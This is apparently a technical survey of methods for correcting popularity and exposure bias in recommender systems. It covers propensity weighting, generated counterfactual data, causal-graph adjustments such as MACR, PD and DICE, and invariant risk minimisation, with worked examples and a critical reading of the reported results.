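For clicks, the propensity θ is the chance that a user who would like an item has clicked on it in the log. Earlier IPS methods used a loss with one term for liked items and one for disliked items. To make this loss unbiased, each click gets a weight of 1/θ on the first term and 1 − 1/θ on the second. At θ = 0.1 the weights are 10 and −9, and large negative weights make training unstable. Mult-BiW uses a softmax loss over the whole catalogue, which has a term only for liked items, so it has no negative weights.

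Its weights come from smoothed propensities. Each propensity is mixed with the average over all items:

smoothed θ = (1 − α) · θ + α · (average θ)

Under full IPS, three items with propensities of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 get weights of 1, 10 and 100. Smoothing with α = 0.5 averages each propensity with their mean, 0.37, and the weights become 1.5, 4.3 and 5.3. Clipping changes only the propensities below the floor, while smoothing moves every propensity towards the mean. The schedule lowers α during training from 1, which means no correction, towards 0, which means full IPS. This lets the model learn good vectors from the raw log before the weights distort it.

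Zhu and colleagues trained matrix factorisation with the same softmax loss and four kinds of weights. Their Recall@20 figures on test sets that contain all items about equally often were:

| Dataset | No weights | Plain IPS | Clipped IPS | Mult-BiW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Books | 0.0947 | 0.0944 | 0.1069 | 0.1161 |
| Google Local | 0.1901 | 0.1904 | 0.2041 | 0.2122 |
| Gowalla | 0.1683 | 0.1664 | 0.1845 | 0.1970 |
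| Yelp | 0.0462 | 0.0454 | 0.0556 | 0.0632 |
| MovieLens-10M | 0.1748 | 0.1352 | 0.1639 | 0.1979 |
| Netflix | 0.1392 | 0.0995 | 0.1364 | 0.1649 |

Plain IPS barely improved results on the first four datasets, even though their test sets have exactly the flat distribution that frequency weights assume. It made results much worse on the other two, MovieLens-10M and Netflix, whose test sets are only roughly flat. The most popular film in MovieLens-10M has 11,739 training clicks, so the weights make the only click on another film count as much as all 11,739 together. With LightGCN as the backbone, plain IPS did help on the first four datasets, raising Recall@20 on Amazon Books from 0.1013 to 0.1256, but it still hurt on MovieLens-10M and Netflix.

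Mult-BiW beat the unweighted model by 12% to 37% in the table. Its average gain over the strongest competing method on each dataset was 9.4% in Recall@20 and 14.8% in NDCG@20, although CPR, a competitor that needs no propensities, reached 0.2205 on Google Local. Zhu and colleagues also found that accuracy fell on popular items and rose on rare ones. This fits the loss that Zhang, Ma and colleagues measured for a similar correction on skewed test data.

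Their theory is weaker than their results. The proof that smoothing reduces bias assumes that α is set to the value that works best on unbiased validation data, which a service may not have. The proof that the plain average is the best value to mix in assumes that errors in the propensities average out to zero, but the paper's argument for smoothing is that click counts systematically understate the propensities of rare items.

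### CausE: real responses to random items

Weights cannot supply a user's response to an item the user never had the chance to see. The most direct way to get such responses is to show users random items and record what they do. Bonner and Vasile's CausE method combines a large log S_c from the existing recommender with a small sample S_t of responses to random recommendations.

CausE keeps one vector per user but gives every item two, one fitted to the log and one fitted to the random sample. The loss has three main parts:

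loss on S_c + loss on S_t + λ · (distance between each item's two vectors)

If λ were zero, the vectors for the random sample would be learned from very little data. If it were very large, the two sets of vectors would be nearly identical and mostly reflect the log. At intermediate values, an item's vector for the random sample stays close to its vector for the log unless the random sample gives enough evidence to move it.

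CausE intervenes on exposure and gets its labels from real users, so it has no generator that could inherit the log's bias. A short later version, *Causal Embeddings for Recommendation* (2019), reports that CausE beat all the baselines on both of its datasets and gained more than they did as the amount of random data grew. However, it needs a sample of random recommendations, which are mostly poor, and most items will have few random views even in a large sample. With a very small sample, it would be better to do as Schnabel and colleagues did and use the random ratings only to estimate how common each of the five star ratings is, which takes far less data than fitting a vector for every item.

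### CaseRec: responses from a simulator

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Sequential Recommenders through Counterfactual Augmentation of System Exposure*, replaced the random users with a simulated one. Their method, CaseRec, uses exposure sequences, which list every item a user saw and whether she clicked it. The recommender is a decision transformer, a sequence model that takes the history and a target reward and predicts the next item the user will click.

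CaseRec intervenes on which items a user saw. It cuts a logged sequence short and generates a new continuation, ten items long in the experiments. One strategy draws the new items at random from the catalogue. The other, Self-Improving, replaces one item with a close neighbour and uses the current recommender to choose the rest. A second transformer, the user simulator, predicts whether the user would have clicked each new item. The recommender then trains on both the logged and generated sequences.

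On KuaiRand, a log of short videos, Zhao and colleagues trained on clicks collected under the platform's ordinary policies and tested on videos shown at random. Recall@20 was 0.0229 with random continuations and 0.0224 with Self-Improving ones, compared with 0.0055 for the best baseline and 0.0040 for an IPS method. When the test data came from the ordinary policies, Self-Improving reached 0.3217, random continuations 0.2948 and the best baseline 0.1718. These rankings fit the design of the two strategies, since random continuations imitate random exposure and Self-Improving stays close to the old policy. Part of the lead over the baselines probably comes from the ignored items in the logs, which most baselines do not use.

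The simulator presumably learns from the same logged sequences. If the old policy showed some type of user only bad documentaries, the simulator may learn that these users never click on documentaries. It would then label every invented documentary as ignored, and the recommender would repeatedly train on that error. Self-Improving adds a second risk because the recommender chooses the items it will later train on, much as in the feedback loop that Mansoury and colleagues simulated. Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy rose and then fell as they added more invented data, and they attribute the fall to noise. Comparing the simulator's predictions with real clicks on a few thousand randomly shown videos would reveal how much bias it has inherited.

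### Diffusion models: invented graphs and invented negatives

Two related methods use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data step by step and can then generate new data from noise. Neither involves asking anyone for a missing response.

*Graph Representation Learning via Causal Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation* (Zhao, Lan and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of the pandemic, when people bought masks and home fitness equipment at the same time. A model trained on those purchases may keep recommending dumbbells to mask buyers after the pandemic has ended. The paper's method, CausalDiffRec, intervenes on the graph that links users to items. A generator adds and removes links to produce several versions of the graph, each representing a different environment, and is trained to make the versions differ. A second component infers an environment label for each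 version, and a diffusion model uses that label to learn user and item vectors that are meant to work in every environment.

The ranking loss still treats logged clicks as positives and randomly chosen unclicked items as negatives. An item that the old policy never showed to a user can therefore still serve as a negative for her, whatever the generated graphs contain. Nothing ensures that the added and removed links resemble a real change, such as the end of a pandemic, and if they do not, the model becomes stable against the wrong variations.

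On the video dataset KuaiRec, Zhao and colleagues report a Recall@20 of 0.1631 for CausalDiffRec, against 0.1266 for the best baseline and 0.1120 for LightGCN. The paper's results on the recipe dataset Food are inconsistent. The main results list a 5.6% gain in Recall@10 over the best baseline, but they also give CausalDiffRec a score of 0.0281 and the baseline InvCF a higher score of 0.0382. CausalDiffRec's Recall@20 on Food is 0.0464 in the main results, 15% above LightGCN, but 0.0409 in the ablation tests, 1% above LightGCN.

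*Causal Negative Sampling via Diffusion Model for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces CNSDiff, which changes the negative examples used in training. Many systems speed up training by choosing hard negatives, the unclicked items that the model currently scores highest for a user. Some of these are items the user would love but has never seen, such as music by an obscure band in their favourite genre, and training then lowers the model's scores for them.

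CNSDiff generates negative examples instead of picking them from the catalogue. It adds noise to the vector of an item the user clicked, then partly removes the noise to get a similar vector. Fewer noise steps give a harder negative. The method keeps the generated vector that scores highest for the user and mixes it with a random negative, increasing the generated vector's weight as training proceeds. Another loss term is meant to keep the environment from influencing the generated vectors.

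The negative label is an assumption, since the user never indicated that she would dislike something so close to an item she clicked. The diffusion model also starts from item vectors that already encode popularity, so its negatives can carry the same bias. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and their ablation results show how serious it can be. On Yelp2018, Recall@20 was 0.0163 for the full method, 0.0079 for ordinary random negatives, and 0.0018 for the method without its three safeguards. Removing any one safeguard brought the result below that of random negatives. Their direct test for false negatives is lenient, because it counts a generated vector as a false negative only if its cosine similarity to an item in the test set exceeds 0.99. A vector that has been through noise can easily fall below that threshold and still represent something the user wants.

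Zhao and colleagues report that CNSDiff improves on the best baselines by 13.96% on average. Their results actually give about 15.6%, because they list the gain in Recall@20 on KuaiRec as 2.23% when the scores, 0.1384 against 0.1132, give 22%. But the 0.1132 is their score for CausalDiffRec, which scored 0.1631 in its own paper. The simplest baseline has identical KuaiRec scores in both papers, so the tests were presumably the same. By the earlier figure, CausalDiffRec is well ahead of CNSDiff on this measure.

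### GenCAR: responses from a language model

*GenCAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to supply the missing responses. An encoder first splits each user's history into a preference vector, an environment vector and leftover noise. The method then replaces the environment vector with one for the target conditions and keeps the other two fixed. For one shopper in the Coat data, bomber jackets made up half the logged interactions. Under simulated random exposure, their share fell to a third, and packable jackets and rain jackets made up 22% each.

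A language model cannot interpret a user's preference vector, so GenCAR gives the model descriptions of the five catalogue items that best match the vector, along with a description of the target conditions. The model proposes other items from the catalogue and scores how well each one fits. GenCAR discards proposals that are too far from the preference vector and uses the rest as positive examples for further training, which changes only the item vectors.

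The distance limit is loose, since a proposal with a cosine similarity of just 0.3 passes. It also depends on a preference vector that the encoder learned from the biased log. If that vector still reflects popularity, both the five items in the prompt and the filter will favour popular proposals. The language model may add its own bias towards famous items. The operator must describe the target conditions in advance, so the method suits foreseeable shifts.

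GenCAR later applies a statistical test to the recommendations, not to the training examples. A small model learns to predict the language model's scores. For each candidate recommendation, GenCAR counts the known misfits (pairs that the language model scored poorly) that look at least as good as the candidate. If 2 of 99 known misfits do, the p-value is (1 + 2)/(1 + 99) = 0.03. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard rule for many simultaneous tests, then keeps as many candidates as it can while holding the expected share of misfits among them below a chosen level, here 30%.

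The observed share of misfits was between 5% and 20% on five datasets, well under the limit. But the test is strict and kept no more than 7% of candidate pairs on any dataset. On Coat, it kept 16 of 1,376 pairs, 3 of which were misfits.

GenCAR's recommendations improved even without the test. Recall@10 rose over its own backbone from 0.0856 to 0.0950 on MovieLens-100K, from 0.0639 to 0.0761 on Coat and from 0.0046 to 0.0066 on Amazon-Book. On Coat, however, plain matrix factorisation scored 0.0726, so GenCAR's gain was about 5% over this simple model, compared with 19% over its backbone. IPS, CausE and CausalDiffRec all scored below plain matrix factorisation on Coat and MovieLens-100K in the same runs. The best evidence that the language model's proposals themselves help is a separate test on Coat, in which Wang and colleagues added the same number of examples from different sources. Recall@10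 was 0.0720 with the language model's examples, 0.0641 with random ones and 0.0653 with ones that favoured rare items. On the games dataset Steam, where only 38% of users had generated examples, the extra training gave no gain.

The 30% limit applies to items that the language model judges unsuitable. Wang and colleagues prove that the share of items that are actually unsuitable for the users can exceed 30% by as much as the share of unsuitable items that the model wrongly approved. Measuring that excess would require responses from real users.

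## Removing or adjusting popularity with a causal graph

Causal-graph methods change how a recommender computes its scores, rather than changing its training data with weights or invented examples. Their designers draw a causal graph of what they think leads to a click, then work out which part of popularity's influence to remove from the score. They disagree about where popularity belongs in the graph, and so about what to do with it.

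### Causal graphs and backdoor adjustment

A causal graph joins variables with arrows that run from causes to effects and never loop back. A simple one for recommendation has four arrows:

- user → click
- item → click
- popularity → click
- popularity → item

"Item" means the item that the service shows. The third arrow represents people following the crowd, and the fourth represents the service showing popular items more often. Popularity is therefore a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables move together whether or not one affects the other. Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Inference in Recommender Systems*, give the example of quality, which raises both a product's price and people's liking for it, so expensive products may sell better even though nobody prefers to pay more.

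The do-operator marks the difference between observing a value and setting it. P(click | item) is the click rate on the occasions when the service happened to show the item. P(click | do(item)) is the click rate if the service showed it regardless of its popularity, which amounts to deleting the arrow from popularity to item. A service could measure this by showing items at random. Backdoor adjustment estimates it from the ordinary log, with z standing for the level of popularity:

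P(click | item) = Σ_z P(click | item, z) · P(z | item)

P(click | do(item)) = Σ_z P(click | item, z) · P(z)

The name refers to the path item ← popularity → click, which enters "item" through an incoming arrow. The two formulas differ only in their weights. The observed rate averages over the popularity levels at which the service showed this item, and the adjusted rate averages over the levels found in the log as a whole. Suppose that 20% of all showings involve an item at a high level of popularity:

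| | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of its showings at high popularity | 90% | 20% |
| Click rate at high popularity | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Click rate at low popularity | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Observed click rate | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Adjusted click rate | 0.14 | 0.20 |

People click on B more often at either level of popularity, but A looks better in the log because the service mostly showed A while it was popular.

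The adjustment works only if the log records every important confounder. Popularity is easy to count, but the log may not record an advertising campaign. Each item must also appear at every level of popularity, or P(click | item, z) cannot be estimated at the missing levels. This requirement is the positivity condition that also limits propensity weights.

### MACR: popularity as a direct effect on the score

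In *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Reasoning for Eliminating Popularity Bias in Recommender System*, Wei, Feng and colleagues (2020) use a causal graph in which user and item affect the click score through how well they match, and each also affects it directly. The item's direct effect represents its popularity, and the user's represents how readily she clicks on anything. The graph has no arrow from popularity to exposure. They attribute popularity bias to the item's direct effect and set out to remove that effect.

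Their method, MACR, trains three branches together:

training score = match × item term × user term

The match is the backbone's usual score. One small neural network computes the item term from the item's vector alone, and another computes the user term from the user's vector alone. Both terms lie between 0 and 1. The main loss trains the full product to predict clicks, and two smaller losses train the item term and the user term to predict them separately. Because the item network receives no information about the user, it can do little better than learn how often people click on each item. Wei and colleagues confirmed that the learned item term rises with an item's click count.

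When the model ranks items, MACR asks what the score would have been if the match had carried no information. It replaces the match with a constant c and subtracts the result:

final score = match × item term × user term − c × item term × user term = (match − c) × item term × user term

Suppose item A has a match of 0.6 and an item term of 0.9, and B has a match of 0.7 and an item term of 0.5. The user term is the same for both and can be left out:

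| c | Score of A | Score of B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.35 | A |
| 0.475 | 0.1125 | 0.1125 | tie |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.05 | B |
| 1 | −0.36 | −0.15 | B |

When c is below 0.475, the more popular item ranks higher, and above that the better match does. As c grows further, the match matters less, and the ranking approaches a list ordered from least to most popular. The constant therefore sets the strength of a popularity penalty, and its best value depends on how popular the items in the test data are. A large c works better when the test set has equal numbers of clicks per item, and a small one works better when the clicks are as skewed as in the log.

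In Wei and colleagues' theory, c is the match between an average user and an average item, which can be computed from the trained vectors. In practice, they tuned c on validation data sampled evenly over items, like their test data. On the news dataset Adressa, MACR with LightGCN kept improving until c reached 29. If most match scores were well below 29, match − c was negative for nearly every item, so a higher item term meant a lower rank.

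The user term multiplies all of a user's scores by the same positive number, so it cannot change the order of that user's list. It can only help during training, and it helped little. On Adressa, the hit rate (the share of users with at least one hit in their top 20) was 0.111 for plain matrix factorisation and 0.140 for MACR. Removing the user branch from MACR lowered the hit rate to 0.137, and removing the item branch lowered it to 0.116.

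Wei and colleagues also tested a simpler correction, which learns one extra number per item during training and drops it from the final score. With LightGCN as the backbone, Recall@20 was:

| Dataset | LightGCN | One number per item, dropped | MACR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adressa | 0.098 | 0.109 | 0.127 |
| Globo (news) | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.059 |
| MovieLens-10M | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.049 |
| Yelp2018 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.031 |
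| Gowalla | 0.045 | 0.048 | 0.077 |

The simpler correction removes only the popularity that the extra number absorbed and leaves the rest in the vectors. MACR can subtract whatever amount performs best on the validation data, which may explain part of its lead. With this penalty, MACR recommended the most popular group of items less often, yet recall rose most for that group, so the remaining recommendations of those items went to users who were more likely to want them.

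### PD and PDA: popularity as a confounder

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Intervention for Leveraging Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, use the graph with four arrows. They object to removing the arrow from popularity to click, since some items are popular because they are good or timely. They attribute the harm to the arrow from popularity to item, which inflates clicks on items the service already favours.

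Their model multiplies a user's interest by the item's popularity:

training score = interest(u, i) × m^γ

Here m is the item's share of all interactions in the period when the click occurred, and γ sets how strongly popularity counts. The interest comes from matrix factorisation, passed through a function that keeps it positive. Putting this score into the backdoor formula gives

Σ_z interest(u, i) · z^γ · P(z) = interest(u, i) × (average of z^γ)

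The average is the same for every item, so it cannot affect the ranking. The adjustment therefore consists of multiplying by popularity during training and leaving it out afterwards. Zhang, Feng and colleagues call this method Popularity-bias Deconfounding (PD).

A second version, Popularity-bias Deconfounding and Adjusting (PDA), multiplies the interest by a forecast of popularity when it ranks items:

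forecast = latest popularity + α · (latest popularity − previous popularity)

Take a film with an interest of 0.8 whose popularity has fallen from 0.2 to 0.1, and one with an interest of 0.6 whose popularity has risen from 0.05 to 0.10. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.5:

| | Falling film | Rising film |
|---|---|---|
| PD score | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Forecast | 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05 | 0.10 + 0.025 = 0.125 |
| PDA score | 0.8 × √0.05 = 0.18 | 0.6 × √0.125 = 0.21 |

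PD ranks the falling film higher, and PDA ranks the rising one higher. The two films are equally popular now, so only their trends can reverse the order, which happens once α exceeds 0.34. The reversal also requires γ to exceed 0.31. Zhang, Feng and colleagues tried values of γ only up to 0.25, and at that value the falling film would stay just ahead. Their forecasts therefore change the ranking less than the forecast in this example does.

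PD has to divide the log into periods. If each item had a single popularity figure for the whole log, the model would never be trained on the same item at two levels of popularity, so it could not separate the item's appeal from its popularity. A version of PD with one figure per item did far worse on all three datasets. Shorter periods make the forecast more current but leave fewer clicks per item. On the video dataset Kwai, accuracy fell slightly when Zhang, Feng and colleagues divided the last period too finely, because each item then had too few clicks for a reliable count.

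They tested on later data, as a live service would. They cut each log into ten periods of equal length, trained on the first nine and used the tenth for validation and testing. Recall@20 was:

| Method | Kwai | Douban Movie | Tencent (short videos) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation (MF) | 0.0054 | 0.0274 | 0.0553 |
| MF, re-ranked with a tuned popularity correction | 0.0070 | 0.0282 | 0.0556 |
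| PD | 0.0143 | 0.0453 | 0.0715 |
| MF × forecast | 0.0201 | 0.0486 | 0.1072 |
| PDA | 0.0288 | 0.0565 | 0.1398 |

Adding popularity back raised accuracy on every dataset and doubled PD's score on Kwai. Recent popularity alone is a strong signal in tests like this. Recommending the previous period's most popular items to every user scored 0.0074 on Kwai and 0.0398 on Douban Movie, higher than matrix factorisation on both.

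### DICE: separating interest from conformity

MACR and PD each give popularity a term of its own, which is the same for all users apart from a scaling factor. But two people can buy the same bicycle for different reasons. Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling User Interest and Conformity for Recommendation with Causal Embedding*, contrast a sports lover who wants its particular tyres with an office worker who buys it because it sells well. Their method, DICE, gives every user and every item two vectors, one for interest and one for conformity, and adds the two inner products:

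score = interest score + conformity score

The log shows only that a click happened, and infinitely many pairs of numbers add up to the same total. To tell the two causes apart, Zheng and colleagues use the fact that a click is a collider, a variable with two arrows pointing into it. Interest and conformity may be unrelated in general, but once a click has happened, weak evidence for one cause makes the other more likely. DICE compares each clicked item with one the user did not click:

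- If the clicked item is the more popular one, its conformity score should be higher, and so should its total. Its interest score could be higher or lower.
- If the clicked item is the less popular one, its conformity score should be lower but its total higher, so its interest score must be higher by more than the difference in conformity.

Suppose a user clicks on a little-known film and ignores a hit. If their conformity scores are 0.3 and 1.2, the little-known film's interest score must be more than 0.9 higher than the hit's. Zheng and colleagues turn these inequalities into BPR losses and add a term that penalizes similarity between the interest and conformity vectors. Early in training, they compare only items with very different click counts, where the inequalities are most reliable, and then gradually reduce the required difference.

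DICE's second comparison also assumes that the user saw the popular item. This assumption is fairly safe, since users are most likely to have seen popular items.

On test sets that Zheng and colleagues sampled evenly over items, DICE raised Recall@20 for LightGCN from 0.1378 to 0.1812 on MovieLens-10M and from 0.1026 to 0.1420 on Netflix. The best of their inverse propensity baselines reached 0.1478 and 0.1157. DICE lost this advantage in the time-split tests by Zhang, Feng and colleagues, where it scored 0.0053 on Kwai and 0.0273 on Douban Movie, level with plain matrix factorisation. They found that it suppressed the most popular items too strongly on Kwai and Tencent and favoured moderately popular ones. But when they multiplied DICE's scores by the popularity forecast, Recall@20 on Kwai rose to 0.0245, compared with 0.0201 for matrix factorisation with the same forecast. This suggests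 that DICE had learned more about people's interests than its own ranking showed.

### Popularity that differs between users and over time

*Debiasing Recommendation with Personal Popularity* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) defines an item's personal popularity for a given user as the share of similar users who clicked on it. Similar users are those whose clicked items overlap most with the given user's. For about 85% of users in MovieLens-1M, more than 20 of the 50 films with the highest personal popularity were not among the 50 most popular overall. Films with high personal popularity also received higher ratings.

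Their method, PPAC, estimates a direct effect of popularity and subtracts it, as MACR does, but it multiplies the match by separate terms for personal and overall popularity. It then keeps an adjustable share ε of their joint direct effect. At ε = 0 it removes the whole effect, as MACR's theory requires, and at ε = 1 it removes none.

CausalEPP, the method that Tan and colleagues proposed in 2025, also follows how people's taste for popular items changes. On Douban-Movie, they counted 14,709 users who moved from clicking often on popular films to clicking on them rarely, and 18,459 who moved the other way. They define a user's personal popularity s as the share of her clicks in the past six months that went to items then in the top 20%. An item's local popularity p is its share of all clicks in the same window. The score is

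tanh(quality + conformity) × softplus(match)

conformity = e^(−α·|s − p|) × p × (a learned number for the item)

The functions tanh and softplus only keep the two factors in a convenient range. Quality is a learned score for each item, and an extra loss trains the scores to order items by their total clicks over the whole log. Tan and colleagues treat this long-run popularity as the benign part and short-run popularity as the confounder. During training they replace p with its average, following the backdoor formula. When they rank items, they extend recent trends in p and s a few steps into the future.

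The exponential term should give a larger conformity effect when the user's taste for popular items, s, matches the item's popularity, p. As printed, however, the formula compares numbers on different scales, because s can be 0.8 while p, a share of clicks, is usually close to zero even for a very popular item. With α = 0.5, the term is about 0.67 for almost every item when s = 0.8 and about 0.90 when s = 0.2, so users who prefer popular items get a smaller conformity effect. Unless the code rescales p, the term does not do what Tan and colleagues intend. Consistent with this, removing it lowered Recall@20 by only 2% to 5%, while removing the quality term lowered it by 4% to 18%.

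With LightGCN as the backbone and tests on the latest tenth of each log, Recall@20 was:

| Method | Ciao (reviews) | Amazon-Music | Douban-Movie |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGCN | 0.0181 | 0.0528 | 0.0227 |
| PDA | 0.0204 | 0.0698 | 0.0409 |
| PPAC | 0.0245 | 0.0705 | 0.0485 |
| CausalEPP with forecasts | 0.0303 | 0.0741 | 0.0514 |
| CausalEPP with p set to its average | 0.0144 | 0.0514 | 0.0253 |

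The variant in the last row holds local popularity at its average when the model ranks items, so that the model no longer favours currently popular items. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, this reduced accuracy by about 41% on average across Recall@20 and NDCG@20, and made the method less accurate than plain LightGCN on two of the three datasets.

### Subtracting popularity from a finished model

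Some methods correct for popularity in a trained model without a causal graph. The simplest approach is to rescale the scores. *Evolution of Popularity Bias* (2022) describes a method by Steck that multiplies each predicted score by a weight inversely proportional to the item's popularity. Other methods edit the vectors. In *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Unbalanced Interactions* (2022), Ren, Wang and colleagues keep a running total of the pulls and pushes on each vector during training. After training, they use it to remove a popularity component from the vector.

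Islam, Zheleva and Wang (2025), in *Post-hoc Popularity Bias Correction in GNN-based Collaborative Filtering*, need only the finished vectors. Their method, PPD, first scores each logged click by how far popularity explains it:

popularity score = (item's average similarity to all users) − (item's similarity to the user's other items)

The second part includes a small deduction for pairs of items that are both popular. For each user, PPD averages the vectors of her clicked items twice, once giving more weight to clicks that popularity explains and once giving more weight to the other clicks. The difference between the two averages gives a popularity direction, and PPD removes the part of her vector that lies along it. It does the same for each item, using the users who clicked on it. LightGCN then combines the cleaned vectors over the graph as usual.

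For example, if a user's vector is (3, 4) and her popularity direction is (1, 0), the cleaned vector is (0, 4). Liu and colleagues found one popularity axis shared by all items, while PPD allows a separate direction for each user and item.

Islam and colleagues tested PPD on data with random or full exposure. Compared with LightGCN, it raised Recall@20 from 0.1572 to 0.2407 on Coat, from 0.1403 to 0.1505 on Yahoo!R3, and from 0.0055 to 0.0988 on KuaiRec, where PPAC was second at 0.0345. The KuaiRec gain is less impressive than it looks because LightGCN did no better there than a random order, which would score about 20/3,327, or 0.006, on the 3,327 videos ranked. On Yahoo!R3, MACR scored 0.0089, less than half of what a random order would get. PPD took 0.11 minutes on Coat, compared with 2.97 for training LightGCN from scratch, but on KuaiRec it took 112 minutes, almost as long as training.

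### What the graph adds to a tuned penalty

Taking logarithms turns PD's training score into a sum:

ln(training score) = ln(interest) + γ · ln(m)

PD therefore learns interest alongside a log-popularity term and drops the term after training. Cheng used a very similar method on Alibaba's shopping logs, giving ln p(i) its own term. PDA replaces the old term with a popularity forecast. These methods could be written down without a graph, but the graph gives a reason to include the term during training, before popularity has influenced the vectors, rather than penalise popular items at the end.

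The results by Zhang, Feng and colleagues support that advice. The tuned re-ranking barely improved on matrix factorisation, while PD improved on it by 29% to 165%. Part of the gap may come from PD's use of popularity by period, since the version with a single popularity figure for the whole log did much worse. The comparison with forecasts is better controlled, because both models received the same forecast. Multiplying the forecast into ordinary matrix factorisation gave 61% to 73% of PDA's gain, and training with the popularity term gave the rest. PDA outperformed this simple combination by 16% on Douban Movie and 43% on Kwai.

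The graph does not determine how strong the correction should be, so researchers chose c in MACR, γ in PD and ε in PPAC by trying values on validation data, just as they would tune a penalty. They also cannot tell from a click log which graph is right, because a model built on either one can fit the same clicks. They can at least use randomly exposed data to check whether removing the arrow from popularity to click, as MACR does, would discard real appeal.

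The choice also depends on what the operator wants to predict. Next week's clicks will depend on what is popular next week, so a score that predicts them should include a popularity forecast. A score for finding items that suit a user but have had little exposure should use interest alone. PD supports both uses with one trained model, because an operator can set the popularity exponent to zero for one list and use a forecast for another.

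## Learning preferences that stay stable across environments

Invariant learning compares several environments, which are subsets of the data in which spurious correlations differ, and keeps only the relations between users, items and clicks that are the same in all of them. The designer doesn't have to identify the unstable factor, which could be popularity, a holiday or a lockdown. MACR, PD and DICE, by contrast, require the designer to decide in advance that popularity causes the bias and where it belongs in the causal graph. However, invariant learning needs data divided into environments, and most recommendation logs aren't divided this way.

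### One stable signal and one unstable signal

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) tested their approach on images of handwritten digits coloured red or green. Colour predicted the label better than shape did in the training data, but its link to the label reversed in the test data. The same setup can describe a recommender, with taste in place of shape and popularity in place of colour.

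Suppose half of all user-item pairs end in a click, and the model has two yes-or-no signals for each pair: whether the item fits the user's taste and whether it is popular. A signal is correct if it is yes when the pair ends in a click and no when it doesn't, and the two signals' errors are independent.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste signal correct | 75% | 75% | 75% |
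| Popularity signal correct | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| Loss of the ERM model | 0.286 | 0.423 | 1.381 |
| Loss of a model that uses taste alone | 0.562 | 0.562 | 0.562 |

ERM pools the two training environments, where popularity is correct 85% of the time overall. The best pooled model adds the two signals, with a weight of ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 on taste and ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73 on popularity. Because popularity has the larger weight, the model follows it whenever the signals disagree, so its accuracy is 90% and 80% in the two training environments and 10% at test.

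Giving the harder environment more weight does not help, because popularity predicts correctly at least 80% of the time in any mixture of the two. The only evidence in the training data against relying on popularity is that its accuracy is 90% in one environment and 80% in the other.

### Invariant risk minimisation and V-REx

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) divides a model into a representation Φ, which computes something from the user and the item, and a final step w, which turns the result into a prediction. If R_e is the average loss, or risk, in environment e, the objective is

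minimise Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ), with w the best possible final step on top of Φ in every environment

The condition requires any given value of Φ to imply the same chance of a click in every environment. The taste signal meets it, since a yes means a 75% chance of a click in both environments. The popularity signal does not, since a yes means a 90% chance in one and 80% in the other.

Checking every possible final step during training is impractical, so Arjovsky and colleagues fix w at 1 and penalise a slope instead. This version is known as IRMv1:

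minimise Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (slope of R_e(w · Φ) in w, at w = 1)² ]

The slope in an environment is zero if scaling all the scores slightly up or down would not reduce the loss there. A score that uses popularity alone, with its confidence set at 85%, is too cautious in environment 1 (slope −0.087) and too confident in environment 2 (slope 0.087). The taste score has a slope of zero in both.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) proposes a simpler penalty, V-REx, which compares only the losses:

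minimise Σ_e R_e + β · (variance of R_e across environments)

The ERM model's losses of 0.286 and 0.423 have a variance of 0.0047, while the taste model's losses have zero variance. But the ERM model has the lower total loss, 0.709 against 1.125, so the taste model has the lower penalized loss only when β exceeds about 89. With a smaller β, the penalty is too weak to remove popularity from the model.

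In the example, a model's loss is a linear function of how often popularity is correct, so its test loss can be extrapolated from its two training losses. Popularity is correct 10% of the time at test, and 10% = 8 × 80% − 7 × 90%, so the ERM model's test loss is 8 × 0.423 − 7 × 0.286 = 1.38. A model with the same loss in both training environments keeps that loss however often popularity is correct at test time.

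On the coloured digits, test accuracy was 68.7% for V-REx, 66.9% for IRM and 17.1% for ERM, where 75% is the best possible. The paper marks some of its figures as tuned on the test set. DomainBed is a benchmark that compares such methods under common rules. When settings were chosen there using only data from the training environments, average accuracy on the coloured digits was 52.1% for V-REx, 51.8% for IRM and 52.0% for ERM. The example shows why tuning is hard. The model that uses popularity will always score higher on validation data from the two training environments, because it is right 85% of the time there and the taste model only 75%.

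The two penalties fail under different conditions. V-REx penalizes any difference in loss between environments, so it performs badly if one environment is simply noisier. If people click more carelessly at weekends, even a perfect model of taste has a higher loss then, and the penalty pushes the model to do worse on weekdays. IRM tolerates extra noise in numerical outcomes such as ratings, because the noise widens their spread without changing their average. This advantage is smaller with clicks, because careless clicking changes the probability of a click.

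### A zero penalty on the wrong model

The IRMv1 penalty can be zero for a model that still uses popularity. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, describe a case in which the stable signal is correct 90% of the time in both environments and the unstable one 89% and 60%. With clicks coded as 1 and missing clicks as −1, and squared error as the loss, two of the models with a penalty of exactly zero are:

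| | Score if the item fits and is popular | Score if it fits and is unpopular | Loss in environment 1 | Loss in environment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taste alone | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Taste and popularity | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.43 |

The scores for items that do not fit the user's taste mirror these. In environment 1, the model that uses popularity scores unpopular items too high, since the best value there is 0.05, and popular items slightly too low. In environment 2, both errors are reversed. Multiplying all the scores by one number cannot correct two opposite errors, so the slope is zero in both environments. This model also has the lower average loss, 0.34 against 0.36, so IRMv1 selects it however large λ is.

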